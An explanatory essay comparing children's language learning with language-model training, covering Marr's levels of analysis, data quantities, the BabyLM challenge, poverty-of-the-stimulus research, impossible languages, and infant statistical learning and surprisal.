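# How Human and Machine Learning Differ, and What Understanding Means for Each

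## How a child learns and how a language model is trained

Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether "learning" means the same thing for people and AI systems. Most of the dispute concerns language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train a language model to predict the next piece of a text, then usually train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks.

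A two-year-old hears the word "dog" while a dog barks behind a fence, or while her father points at one. She starts to say it and perhaps calls a cow a dog for a few weeks, until someone corrects her. A language model that learns only from text never sees or hears a dog. It receives strings of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside it until it gives "dog" a high probability after "The postman ran from the" and a low probability after "She boiled the". Both learn to use the word correctly in new sentences.

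A definition of learning that covers both a child and a language model has to be broad. Here, learning means a lasting change in a system that comes from its experience and alters what it does afterwards. Growing taller does not count because it does not come from experience in the relevant way, and getting tired does not count because it does not last. A sea slug that stops flinching at a harmless touch does count, so saying that a child and a model both learn does not imply that they are much alike.

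### Networks, weights and brains

A language model is a neural network. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes neural networks as systems that learn to do a task from data, whereas an ordinary program follows rules that somebody wrote. The network consists of layers of simple units, called neurons after brain cells. Each connection between units has a number called a weight. A unit multiplies each number it receives by the weight on that connection, adds up the results, puts the sum through a fixed function and passes the answer to the next layer. If the inputs are 1 and 0.5 and the weights are 0.8 and −0.4, the sum is 0.6. A common choice of function leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Whatever a large model can do comes from the arrangement of its layers and the values of its weights, often billions of them.

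A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers. Later layers use the preceding tokens to revise this list, so "dog" ends up with different numbers in "hot dog" and "guide dog". This mechanism is called attention, and the network design that relies on it is called the transformer.

Training has two stages. In pretraining, developers run a huge body of text through the network, often trillions of words from websites, books and other sources. At each point, the network gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The text contains the right answer, so nobody has to supply one. The lower the probability the network gave to the actual next token, the larger the error. Backpropagation calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and a small correction to the weights makes that token slightly more probable next time. Pretraining produces a base model,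 which can plausibly continue almost any text but does not reliably follow instructions. Given a question, it may add more questions, as if continuing an exam paper.

Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers train it on examples of good replies, then on people's rankings of alternative replies. They also use reinforcement learning, or training by reward. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm.

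Developers then usually freeze the weights and release the model, so its conversations with users don't change them. If a user makes up a word and defines it, the model can use the word properly for the rest of the conversation. Researchers call this in-context learning, but the network is the same after the conversation as it was before, so this is at best a borderline case of learning by the definition above.

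Systems trained in this way now do much more than chat. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reported that Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis in a form that computers can check step by step. But these systems' abilities are still uneven. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

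Unlike a language model whose weights are frozen after training, a child keeps learning throughout life, even while she uses what she has already learned. Her brain contains billions of nerve cells, which signal to one another across junctions called synapses. Experience strengthens some of these connections and weakens others, a lasting change that neuroscientists call synaptic plasticity. Weights resemble synapses because the people who designed the first artificial networks took the idea from the brain, but the two kinds of connection can still change in very different ways.

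### Same process, and understanding

Whether a language model learns by the same kind of process as a child is a separate question from whether it understands what it has learned to talk about, though people often argue as if answering one answered the other.

Two pupils in the same classroom may both learn to divide by a fraction by turning it upside down and multiplying, though only one can explain why this works. Both learned with a human brain, so a human way of learning does not guarantee understanding. It is less clear whether a very unhuman way of learning rules it out. Some philosophers hold that understanding needs a body or conscious experience, and on those accounts it matters a great deal what kind of system is learning. It hardly matters on accounts that look only at what a system can do. Millière and Buckner point out that researchers use words like "understanding" and "reasoning"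 in different senses, which partly explains why two well-informed people can look at the same system and reach opposite conclusions.

People most often confuse how a language model is trained with what it understands when they argue that it only predicts the next word and therefore cannot understand anything. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy and find two mistakes in it. The argument ignores post-training, which optimises the model for things other than prediction. It also treats the objective that shaped a system as a full description of what the system does. Natural selection shaped human brains by favouring people who left descendants, but leaving descendants is not a full description of what a person does when solving an algebra problem.

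The training objective still matters, though. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4, a model from 2023, to count the letters in a list. The model was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30, but only 17% of the time when it was 29. The proposed explanation is that "30" appears more often in written text than "29", so a system trained on prediction favours it even where frequency should be irrelevant. GPT-4's scores are too old to show what current models can do. But the experiment shows that a training objective can affect performance on an unrelated task, and researchers would not have known to look for this effect without asking what the model was trained to do.

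### Three ways of being the same

Calling two processes "the same" means little without specifying the level at which they are being described. Cognitive scientists usually do this with a framework from the neuroscientist David Marr, whose book *Vision* (1982) separated three levels at which one can explain any system that handles information: the problem it solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical machinery that carries out the procedure. He called these computational theory, representation and algorithm, and hardware implementation.

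Marr explained the levels with a supermarket cash register. The problem it solves is addition. Marr argued that it should add rather than, say, multiply because of what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total should not depend on the order in which the goods reach the cashier, or on whether shoppers sort them into two piles and pay for each separately. Returning an item should cancel its price. Together these conditions define addition. The procedure is a way of writing numbers and a series of steps for adding them. Typically, the register uses ordinary digits and adds them from the right, with a carry when a column goes over nine. The machinery is wires and transistors.

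A child who adds on paper from right to left, carrying when she has to, solves the same problem as a cash register and may well follow the same procedure, but with completely different machinery. Her younger brother, who counts up on his fingers, solves the problem with much the same machinery as his sister but by a different procedure. Whether the girl and the register are doing the same thing therefore depends on whether the question is about the problem, the procedure or the machinery.

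The levels constrain one another only loosely. Marr's example was a computer built from Tinkertoys, a children's wooden building set, that plays noughts and crosses by the standard method that cannot lose. So an explanation can be right at one level and wrong at another. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that explicit rules and symbols may be a good account of the problem a human mind solves even if the mind's actual procedure uses neither.

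Without opening a system up, we can tell which procedure it uses mostly from the way it goes wrong. The boy gets slower as the numbers get bigger, while his sister is more likely to forget a carry. Marr relied on this sort of evidence in his work on how the brain combines the images from the two eyes. Experiments on human perception convinced him that the brain does not use the first procedure he and Tomaso Poggio had proposed, though their account of the problem did not change.

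### The child and the model, level by level

The case for likeness is strongest when we compare what people and machines learn to do. *The New Associationism* (2026), a philosophical paper on what AI can teach us about human learning, calls their learning tasks "recognizably similar", since both learn to use language, play chess and recognise new objects. The strength of this comparison depends on how generally the task is described. "Come to use words as other speakers use them" fits the child and the model equally well. "Predict the next token" fits pretraining exactly, and Ku and colleagues note that this objective is one of the few things about these systems that we understand well, because people wrote it down. Nobody wrote down an objective for the child, who may say "dog" because she wants her father to look or because she wants the dog.

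*Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language* (2026) takes the view that the transformer's machinery has almost nothing in common with the brain's beyond simplified neurons that pass activity along connections. The transformer has no counterpart to the brain's specialised language areas, its many types of synapse or the electrical spikes by which nerve cells fire. This seems correct, but the girl and the cash register shared a procedure without having any parts in common.

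"Machinery" may also be too coarse a word. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), which proposes a framework for assessing whether AI systems are conscious, splits Marr's bottom level into three: the causal structure of the physical parts, the functions that belong to a living organism, and the organism's coupling to its surroundings. Critics of language models often move between these without distinguishing them. They object that a model runs on silicon, that it never gets hungry, or that it has never touched a dog. Connecting the model to a robot might answer the third objection, but it would not address the other two.

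Most of the real disagreement is about the learning procedure. *Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language* calls the way models learn language "radically different" from the way children do, because models learn by completing text and then from artificial rewards, while children learn in constant interaction with other speakers. These differences in what the learner receives make a different procedure likely, but they do not demonstrate one. The claim that the procedures are the same is also undemonstrated, because, as *The New Associationism* concedes, there is no well-developed theory of the mechanisms of human learning. That paper asks only what would follow if today's AI turned out to be a good model of them.

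Without such a theory, one can still compare behaviour, as Marr did. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, compared the shape of their learning curves. The data for children covered 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months who were learning English, Norwegian or Japanese, and whose parents had reported at least three times which words they said. Frank pictured each word as a bucket that gains a drop each time the child hears the word, and the child starts to say it once the bucket is full. He asked whether the drops stay the same size as the child gets older.

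In the fitted model, a month of hearing speech counts for more as a child gets older. The odds that she says a given word grow with her age raised to some power, which would be 1 if a month counted the same at any age. The estimates ran from 10.6 to 13.3. At 10.6, a 22-month-old has about 2.7 times the odds of saying the word that a 20-month-old has, compared with 1.1 times if the power were 1. Frank's example is a toddler who may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, but a few years later may hear "ibex" a handful of times at the zoo and repeat it the next day.

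Frank then trained small GPT-2 networks, a design from 2019, on up to 24 million words of speech to English-speaking children, roughly what a child has heard by age three. On a comparable measure, the power was close to 1. Separate models trained on larger and larger samples, starting at half a million words, showed no sign of acceleration either.

One possible reason is that children's memory and processing speed improve as they mature, while those of a fixed-size network do not. Another is that children use the words they already know to work out new ones. The study cannot separate these explanations because it relies on statistical fit rather than an experiment that changed one of the causes. It also uses parents' reports of what a child says, which partly measure how much the child talks. The models it tested were small, and Frank allows that larger ones can pick up a word from a few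 examples in their input, though typically only after far more training data than any child receives. The result is therefore evidence against the idea that children and models learn in the same way when the models get ordinary pretraining on about as many words as a child receives, but it is much weaker evidence about the systems now in use.

At a symposium that MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences wrote up in 2025, the MIT cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum said that today's AI "can start very dumb and become very smart", whereas people are "intelligent from the start" and build on that. If he is right, much of the difference between the child and the model exists before either has encountered the word "dog".

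## What each learner starts with and how much data it gets

Before pretraining, a language model has an arrangement of layers and, usually, random weights. With random weights, it gives "dog" and "boil" about the same chance of coming next, whatever words came before. A newborn cannot talk either, but evolution has already organised her brain, and she will learn a language from a tiny fraction of the words that a language model gets. She could need fewer words because of what she is born with, what she sees and does while people talk to her, or the way she learns from it all.

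### Counting the words

Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimates that children hear about a million words a month in very talkative homes and about 100,000 in homes with little talk. By age five, that adds up to roughly 6 million to 60 million words. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, list two other estimates for the same age, 10 to 35 million and 15 to 55 million, both within Frank's range.

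Many companies keep the size of their training data secret, so the best current figures come from developers who release their models openly. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) reports 17 trillion tokens of pretraining data, and *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) reports about 12 trillion. A token is on average about three quarters of an English word, so 17 trillion tokens is roughly 12.75 trillion words. The table divides that figure by the number of words a child hears, assuming the monthly rates stay the same up to age ten.

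| Age | Words heard | Trinity Large's pretraining data, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Five, little talk | 6 million | about 2.1 million |
| Five, much talk | 60 million | about 210,000 |
| Ten, little talk | 12 million | about 1.1 million |
| Ten, much talk | 120 million | about 106,000 |

Even in the talkative home, a child would need about a million years to hear as much. A ten-year-old who reads a lot has also seen tens of millions of words in print, which shrinks the ratio a little. In 2023 Frank put the gap at four or five orders of magnitude, or a factor of 10,000 to 100,000, based on models such as GPT-3, whose training data had 500 billion tokens. The gap has since grown to five or six orders of magnitude.

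The 17 trillion tokens are less varied than the total suggests. DatologyAI, the company that prepared Trinity's data, generated over 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text, mostly by having models rephrase web pages. But even after any plausible discount for repetition, the total is far larger than a child's. Even post-training, which uses a tiny amount of text compared with pretraining, took 45 billion tokens for the open Olmo 3 models, according to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026). That is more than 500 times what a five-year-old has heard in the most talkative home.

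Frank warns that some of the apparent difference between children and models comes from how researchers test them. Researchers give models hard reasoning problems, but give children simple tasks and plenty of help. Still, a typical adult can do most of what researchers ask of models after encountering at most a few hundred million words.

### Training a model on a child's ration

Researchers can test how much the extra text matters by training models without it. The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, limits entrants to 100 million words of training text, or 10 million in a smaller track. Entrants in the larger track could use a collection made up mostly of conversation with children, film subtitles, children's stories and the Simple English edition of Wikipedia (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*).

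The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as "The dogs by the gate are barking" and "The dogs by the gate is barking". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. Individual people score about 90%, and their pooled answers score 96%.

*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reviews the results of the challenge and similar studies. The best model scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. So a network can learn a good deal of English grammar from about as many words as a child hears, most of it from the first 10 million, but it still falls short of the human score. According to evidence cited in the paper, children process sentences much as adults do by the age of five, after about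 50 million words.

Grammar is also what these small models do best. On pairs of sentences that test basic knowledge of the world, the 2025 entrants scored only slightly above 50%. They do not show reliable in-context learning either. Charpentier and colleagues cite earlier research in which the parts of a network that make it possible formed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. A child in Frank's most talkative home would need over 150 years to hear that many words, yet children can learn the rules of a new board game in an afternoon.

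The entries that did best changed the training objective or the design of the network. GPT-BERT, which won in 2024, learns partly by predicting the next word and partly by filling in words hidden in the middle of a text. The organisers used it as a baseline in 2025, and no entry in the 100-million-word track beat its overall score. Filling in hidden words makes it a worse model of a child in one respect, because it uses the words that come after the gap, which a listener would not have heard yet. The best network trained only to predict the next word got 75% on BLiMP after 100 million words.

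Making training more like childhood has helped less than many entrants hoped. The most popular idea in 2025 was curriculum learning, which gives a model easy text before harder text. It does not reliably improve scores when people choose the order. Orders based on the model's own predictions during training have worked better, but parents don't order their speech to children that way.

Child-directed speech has not clearly helped either. In one comparison that Bazin and colleagues report, GPT-2 networks trained on 4.3 million words scored the same whether the words came from conversations with children or from Wikipedia. Speech to children made up only about a tenth of the training text for GPT-BERT's winning entry. Bazin and colleagues conclude that children and these networks work differently, since a good model of a child should benefit from what a child hears. This conclusion is a little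 hasty, because a transcript leaves out the tone of voice, the pointing and the things being talked about, which may be what makes such speech useful. Bazin and colleagues allow for this possibility but count it as another difference between the learners, though it could equally be a difference in the data.

The word limit also makes the models look somewhat more data-efficient than they are, because it counts each text only once however often a model trains on it. Since 2025, entrants have been allowed to train a model on the whole collection up to ten times, and earlier entrants had no limit on repetition. The organisers defended the repetition by arguing that people remember what they hear and can learn from the memory later. Bazin and colleagues reply that nobody has shown that children learn grammar this way.

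For the 2026 edition, Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues kept both word limits and added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese (*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, 2026). According to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026), the best English BLiMP score on the competition's leaderboard by early May was 80.75%, in the 100-million-word track. This was lower than the earlier 86%.

### What comes with the words

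The words a child hears differ from a model's training text in kind as well as number. *Language Learning in LLMs and Babies* (Fyshe, 2025) compares pretraining to sitting a baby in front of a browser that shows random web pages all day. Parents in Western cultures speak to babies in short, clear sentences about toys, food and whatever is in front of them. Babies therefore first learn words like "mommy" and "hi", while models first learn the most common words in text, such as "on", "you" and "his".

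In a study published in *Science* in 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University tested how much a simple learner could learn from sight and sound alone. They used 61 hours of video from a camera that one boy wore on his head at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months, about 1% of his waking hours over that period. They trained a network to match frames of the video with the words people were saying at that moment. Given a word and four pictures from the same footage, the network chose the right picture 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When the pictures showed new examples of the objects on plain backgrounds, it was right only about 35% of the time.

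The network had no inborn idea of what a ball or a cot is, so the result shows that a learner can pick up some nouns from what it sees when it hears them. But its task was easier than the child's, because the researchers gave it written transcripts, while a baby has to find the words in a stream of sound, partly by noticing which sounds tend to occur together. The child's camera also tended to point at whatever he was interested in, which spared the network some of the work of choosing what to look at.

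Sight probably doesn't explain how children learn grammar from so few words, because blind children acquire language too, as Yang and colleagues point out. BabyLM's results with pictures don't help settle this question. Only one team entered the 2025 track that combined images and text, and it scored below the organisers' baselines, perhaps because of how the organisers set up the track.

Frank's other suggestion is conversation. A parent adjusts to what the child seems to follow, and the child can start an exchange herself by pointing, crawling or making a noise, according to Technology Networks' *Toddlers Still Learn Language Faster Than AI*. BabyLM tried a crude version in 2025. The winning model in the interaction track wrote continuations of stories, a larger model graded them for coherence, readability and creativity, and the grades served as rewards. The winning model scored about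 the same as the organisers' baseline for the track, and Charpentier and colleagues say that interaction is not yet as effective as ordinary pretraining on natural text. But grades from a larger model are a poor substitute for a parent who can see what the child is looking at.

### What evolution supplies

None of these differences in the data comes close to explaining a factor of 100,000, so another place to look is what the child has before she hears anything. Some developmental psychologists, notably Elizabeth Spelke, think babies are born with "core knowledge" of a few basic things, including objects, other agents and number. Other researchers think evolution supplies only constraints on how the brain learns, and that these constraints quickly lead to the same knowledge.

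Babies cannot say what they expect, so researchers measure how long babies look at a scene. In an experiment that Karen Wynn published in 1992, five-month-olds saw a doll on a small stage. A screen came up to hide it, and a hand placed a second doll behind the screen. When the screen dropped, the babies looked longer if there was only one doll than if there were two. Wynn argued that they had kept track of both hidden dolls and were surprised to find one missing.

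Critics have proposed simpler explanations. The babies had first seen one doll on the stage, so they may have preferred a familiar sight. A five-month-old has also been awake for well over a thousand hours, which is plenty of time to learn that objects do not vanish. In 2009, Véronique Izard and colleagues left less time for learning by testing babies no more than four days old. They played sequences of four or twelve sounds and showed pictures with four or twelve shapes. The newborns looked longer at the picture whose number matched the sounds. This is good evidence that babies start with some rough sense of quantity, but it does not show that they start with the idea of a hidden object or with anything like counting.

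Evolution cannot have supplied much of this knowledge item by item. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each one of four, which comes to about 750 megabytes. A brain has something like 100 trillion synapses, so the genome is too small to specify the strength of each one. A child must inherit something closer to a recipe for growing a brain that learns certain things easily.

This is one reason to treat the table above with caution. Perhaps pretraining should be compared with a childhood plus the evolution that came before it, though nearly all of that evolution happened before language existed. Jacob Andreas, who spoke at the same symposium as Tenenbaum, said that whatever evolution has given a baby "really has very little to do with language". He thinks it concerns the broader learning and reasoning problems that living things have always faced, and that current language models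 are therefore trained backwards, because they begin with what people write, which is the product of human intelligence, and skip the learning that comes before it.

A language model can also start with weights from an earlier model, whereas a child inherits no synapses from her mother. Solar Open 2, for example, started with copies of the compatible parts of its predecessor's weights.

Some evidence suggests that the right kind of structure makes up for missing data. MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences reports that a group there entered a competition to build machines with the common sense of an infant. Its system, which combined a neural network with a statistical method for inferring what someone wants from their actions, succeeded on 98% of a series of tasks based on infant development. So a machine with the right structure can do these tasks, but babies may do them differently.

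### The rule for asking a question

Linguists have made a more precise case for inborn structure, based on grammar. English speakers turn many statements into questions by moving a helping verb such as "can" or "is" to the front, so that "The dog can swim" becomes "Can the dog swim?" Two rules would give this result. The linear rule moves the first helping verb in the sentence, while the hierarchical rule moves the main clause's helping verb, wherever it appears.

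For most sentences, the two rules produce the same question. Both turn "The dog is chasing a cat that can climb" into "Is the dog chasing a cat that can climb?" They produce different questions when the subject contains a helping verb. From "The dog that can swim is barking", the hierarchical rule produces "Is the dog that can swim barking?" and the linear rule produces "Can the dog that swim is barking?" English speakers don't say the second, and in experiments children from about four and a half consistently follow the hierarchical rule.

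Noam Chomsky used cases like this to argue that children must be born with some knowledge of how languages work. Linguists call this the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, and Yang and colleagues set it out in steps that come to roughly this:

1. A child learning to form questions has to settle on one rule out of many possible ones.
2. What she hears is limited and nearly all of it fits several of the rules. Adults seldom tell her which questions are ungrammatical.
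3. Children nevertheless arrive reliably at the correct rule.
4. It is hard to see how a general-purpose learner could pick out that rule from what the child hears.
5. So children must have an inborn bias, specific to language, that leads them to it.

Critics of step 2 have looked for the sentences that would settle the matter. One older count found that fewer than 0.1% of the sentences people say to children are of this kind, and Yang and colleagues found 0.22% in their own mixture of speech and simple texts. Even a share this small can amount to thousands of sentences. If sentences average five words, 10 million words make 2 million sentences, and 0.22% of them is 4,400. Whether 4,400 is enough depends on the learner.

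I think most people on either side would agree that the move from step 4 to step 5 is weaker than the rest of the argument.

Any learner needs some inductive bias, since infinitely many rules fit any finite set of sentences. A general preference for the simplest account of everything heard so far might be enough, without any bias specific to language, if the hierarchical rule makes the overall account of English simpler.

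Neural networks can be used to test this, because nobody builds rules of grammar into them. As Millière and Buckner point out, large models get far more text than children do, so their success does not directly challenge the argument. It only counts against the stronger claim that nothing could learn grammar from data alone. The tests that bear on the argument limit the data the network gets.

The early results were mixed. In 2018 Thomas McCoy and colleagues trained recurrent networks, an older type, on simple invented English in which both rules fitted every question. Some designs tended to learn the hierarchical rule. In the group's larger 2020 study, only networks given the tree structure of each sentence learned it reliably. *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) reported that transformers, too, tended towards the linear rule.

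Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, traced much of this to the training objective. Earlier researchers had mostly trained networks to produce the question from the statement, so only errors in the question counted. Ahuja and colleagues trained small transformers to predict every word of both sentences, as language models do. They then tested them on statements with a helping verb inside the subject, where a network that used the linear rule would always be wrong. The networks chose the right verb about 75% of the time on average over five training runs, and some runs reached 100%. Networks trained with the other objectives mostly failed.

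Their explanation is close to the general preference for simplicity. The linear rule is simpler for someone who only has to move one verb, but a grammar built from phrases can be the shorter description overall for someone who has to predict whole sentences. Ahuja and colleagues compared both kinds of grammar on a related task, subject–verb agreement, and found that transformers usually generalised hierarchically where the hierarchical grammar gave the better balance of simplicity and fit. They also found that the linear rule remained in the network. By switching off parts of a half-trained network, they uncovered one smaller network that always followed the hierarchical rule and another that always followed the linear one.

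All of this work used artificial sentences. Yang and colleagues instead trained transformers on text closer to what children get, 10 to 100 million words from speech, subtitles and simple books. They then tested the models on pairs of questions, one right and one wrong. The transformers chose the right question only 52 to 56% of the time, and training on more of this text did not help. A GPT-2 model with the same design but about 40 gigabytes of training text got 79%, and GPT-5.4, a much larger recent model, got over 90%, so the low scores are not due to a flaw in the test.

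The networks did better on other constructions. English speakers do not ask "What did the girl see whether he likes?", and the small transformers got 68% on questions of that general sort after 10 million words and about 82% after 100 million. Yang and colleagues also removed every sentence that directly showed the right rule from the training text. This made no consistent difference, so the networks must have been relying on indirect evidence. The researchers also tried building in biases, including a preference for recent words that faded during training to imitate a child's growing memory. These biases improved the networks' grammar in general but did not consistently help with the constructions in the argument.

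Yang and colleagues conclude that such rules could be learned without inborn grammar, but that learning them as efficiently as a child does takes some bias that nobody has yet built into a model. Bazin and colleagues are stricter and say that the small models have neither refuted nor confirmed the argument. On the question rule, the stricter view fits the evidence better. Networks can find the hierarchical rule, but no one has yet shown one doing so reliably from the amount and kind of language a child hears.

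### Impossible languages

If children are born with a bias towards hierarchical rules, there should be languages they could not learn in the normal way, such as one that always negates a sentence by putting "no" after the third word. No known human language works like this. Linguists call such languages impossible, and some argue that we cannot learn much about people from a system that learns them as easily as real ones.

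In the main experiment, Julie Kallini and colleagues trained GPT-2 networks in 2024 on English and on altered versions of it, with rules based on counting words or with the words in a different order. Two of her co-authors, Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald, then drew on the results in a *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* article, arguing that linguists should treat language models as evidence about language, but not as a replacement for linguistic theory.

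Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models are not about natural language*, reject this completely. They hold that human language is a system in the mind that builds hierarchical structures, and that a language model analyses only the strings of words this system produces. They argue that children need very little input, go through stages in which they use structures that adults around them never use, and cannot learn rules based on word order alone, whereas models need huge amounts of text and readily pick up linear patterns. They add that the networks in Kallini's study did worst on English with its words shuffled at random, which is not a language at all. They say the differences between English and the altered languages that did have structure were small or absent, and they cite two later studies in which models did as well on English written backwards as on ordinary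 English.

In their reply, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) say that this misreports the experiment, because every impossible variant was harder for the networks to learn than English. They also deny that a learner has to fail on impossible languages to be informative, since people may not pass that test. They cite a 2003 brain-imaging study in which adults learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as real Italian. Bolhuis and colleagues cite the same study for the opposite purpose, because a brain network that includes Broca's area, which is important for language, responded differently to the impossible rules. Both readings are fair. Adults can learn an odd rule as a puzzle, but the argument is about small children, whom no one could ethically raise on an impossible language.

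The results with backwards English are weaker evidence about a learner's initial biases than they seem. The probability of a two-word sentence is the probability of its first word times the probability of its second word given the first. Starting from the second word and working back gives the same number, and this also holds for longer texts. So a perfect predictor would do equally well in both directions, however strongly it favoured ordinary English at the start. To see those biases, researchers need to look at how quickly the learner improves with a small amount of text.

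Futrell and Mahowald think much of the opposition rests on the mistaken inference that a system trained on strings of words can represent only strings of words. They are right. A child also hears a continuous stream of sound with no sentence diagram attached, and Ahuja and colleagues uncovered hidden hierarchical networks in systems trained on strings. Bolhuis and colleagues object to the energy the models use, comparing the 70 megawatts that one company's data centre needs with the roughly 20 watts a human brain uses. Futrell and Mahowald reply that most linguistic experiments use small models, and that training one at home costs about 36 cents in electricity.

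Futrell and Mahowald's view of inborn bias is milder than their critics suggest. They claim that a bias can be a matter of degree, can come from several sources and need not be specific to language, and that the old picture of a few fixed grammatical switches is no longer the only serious option. They do not claim that models have shown that children start with nothing. Bolhuis and colleagues have no good answer to these claims in their short commentary. But Futrell and Mahowald accept that today's models get too much text and follow a different path from children's, and that it would be informative if some structures proved impossible to learn from a human amount of data. The question rule is currently the best candidate for such a structure.

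## Learning from statistical patterns and predicting what comes next

Before a child can learn grammar from speech, she has to find the words in it. Speakers seldom pause between words, so an unfamiliar language sounds like one long run of syllables. But some syllables follow each other more reliably than others. In "pretty baby", "ty" is a likely syllable after "pre", while "ba" is only one of many that could come after "pretty".

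In *Statistical learning by 8-month-old infants* (1996), Saffran, Aslin and Newport tested whether babies can find words from this kind of pattern alone. They invented four words, "tupiro", "golabu", "bidaku" and "padoti", and had a speech synthesiser say them in random order for two minutes in a flat voice, with no pauses or stresses. The same word never came twice in a row. Each of the 24 babies heard each word 45 times.

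The only clue to where a word ended was the transitional probability between syllables:

transitional probability of Y after X = (times that Y follows X) ÷ (times that X occurs)

The syllable "bi" occurred 45 times and "da" followed it every time, so the transitional probability was 45/45, or 1. "Ku" also occurred 45 times, but the next syllable could be the first syllable of any of the three other words. "Pa" followed it about 15 times, so the transitional probability was 15/45, or about 0.33.

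For the test, a baby sat on a parent's lap while a loudspeaker repeated one three-syllable string until the baby looked away. Babies who know something well tend to get bored with it and listen longer to something new. These babies listened for an average of 7.97 seconds to the words and 8.85 seconds to strings that put the same syllables in an order they had never heard. A second group of 24 babies, who heard a new set of words, had a harder comparison between words and "part-words" such as "pigola", which joins the end of "daropi" to the start of "golatu". The babies had heard "pigola" whenever "golatu" followed "daropi", but they still listened longer to part-words (7.60 seconds) than to words (6.77 seconds).

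This result could mean only that the babies remembered which strings they had heard more often, since by the arithmetic above a word came up 45 times and a part-word about 15. A follow-up by the same researchers, *Computation of Conditional Probability Statistics by 8-Month-Old Infants* (1998), ruled this out by making some words more common than others, so that the words and part-words in the test had occurred equally often. The babies still told them apart.

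This kind of learning is not limited to language or to humans. Kirkham and colleagues (2002) cite experiments in which eight-month-olds did the same with sequences of musical tones, and adult cotton-top tamarins, a kind of monkey, did it with the syllables. Aslin (2017), in *Statistical learning*, stresses that the babies had no instruction, reward or feedback. Still, an artificial language with four words, all of the same length, is much simpler than English, and finding words in a stream of sound doesn't require knowing what they mean or how to put them into a question.

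### Surprisal

Pretraining also teaches a language model which tokens tend to follow others. Surprisal measures the model's error. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and its unit is the bit when the logarithm is base 2.

Suppose the text reads "the dog barked". After "the", the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.25, and after "the dog", it gives "barked" a probability of 0.5. The surprisal of "dog" is 2 bits, because 0.25 is a half times a half, and the surprisal of "barked" is 1 bit. A certain word would have a surprisal of zero, and a one-in-a-thousand word would have about 10 bits. The probability of both words is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, which is 3 bits, so multiplying probabilities adds their surprisals.

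The training error is the average surprisal per token, here 1.5 bits. If adjusting the weights raises the probability of "dog" to 0.5, the average falls to 1 bit. The error for this prediction is the same whether the remaining probability goes to a sensible word like "cat" or a silly one like "of".

In the babies' stream, a perfect predictor would have a surprisal of zero on the second and third syllables of every word. On the first syllable, its surprisal would be about 1.6 bits, because three words are equally likely to come next. Surprisal therefore jumps at the start of each word, and a network trained to predict the next syllable would pick up the word boundaries without being told about words. In this sense, the baby and the model both learn from the order in which items occur, and neither needs labeled answers.

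But it isn't clear that the babies were predicting anything. The experiment tested what they recognised afterwards, and a baby who had merely stored groups of syllables that often occurred together would have behaved the same way. The babies also needed to keep track of only one syllable to find the next boundary, whereas a language model bases each prediction on everything in its input so far, often thousands of tokens.

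The model doesn't have to divide up its input as the babies did, because its text is already cut into tokens. Developers usually choose the tokens in advance with a program that repeatedly joins the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces. The 1998 study ruled out roughly this kind of frequency counting as the explanation for what the babies did. The babies also needed only two minutes of speech, or 180 words, while a network with random weights learns next to nothing from that many words.

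### Do people predict words?

People do predict words, at least some of the time. In a study by Kukona and colleagues (2016), listeners who heard "The boy will eat the white..." looked at a white cake before the speaker named it. Young adults varied a good deal in how much they did this, and those who could quickly name a series of familiar items did it more. Scalp electrodes provide further evidence. Wong, Veldre and Andrews report in *Looking for immediate and downstream evidence of lexical prediction in eye movements* that a wave called the N400, which appears about 300 to 500 milliseconds after a word, is smaller for predictable words. This is weaker evidence of prediction than the glance at the cake, because a word that fits its context may simply be easier to take in once it has arrived.

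How the brain predicts what comes next is less settled. The Transmitter's *Community-designed experiment tests open questions* describes a review that found that prediction in the cortex probably comes from several interacting mechanisms. If so, the brain may have no single counterpart to the next-token objective.

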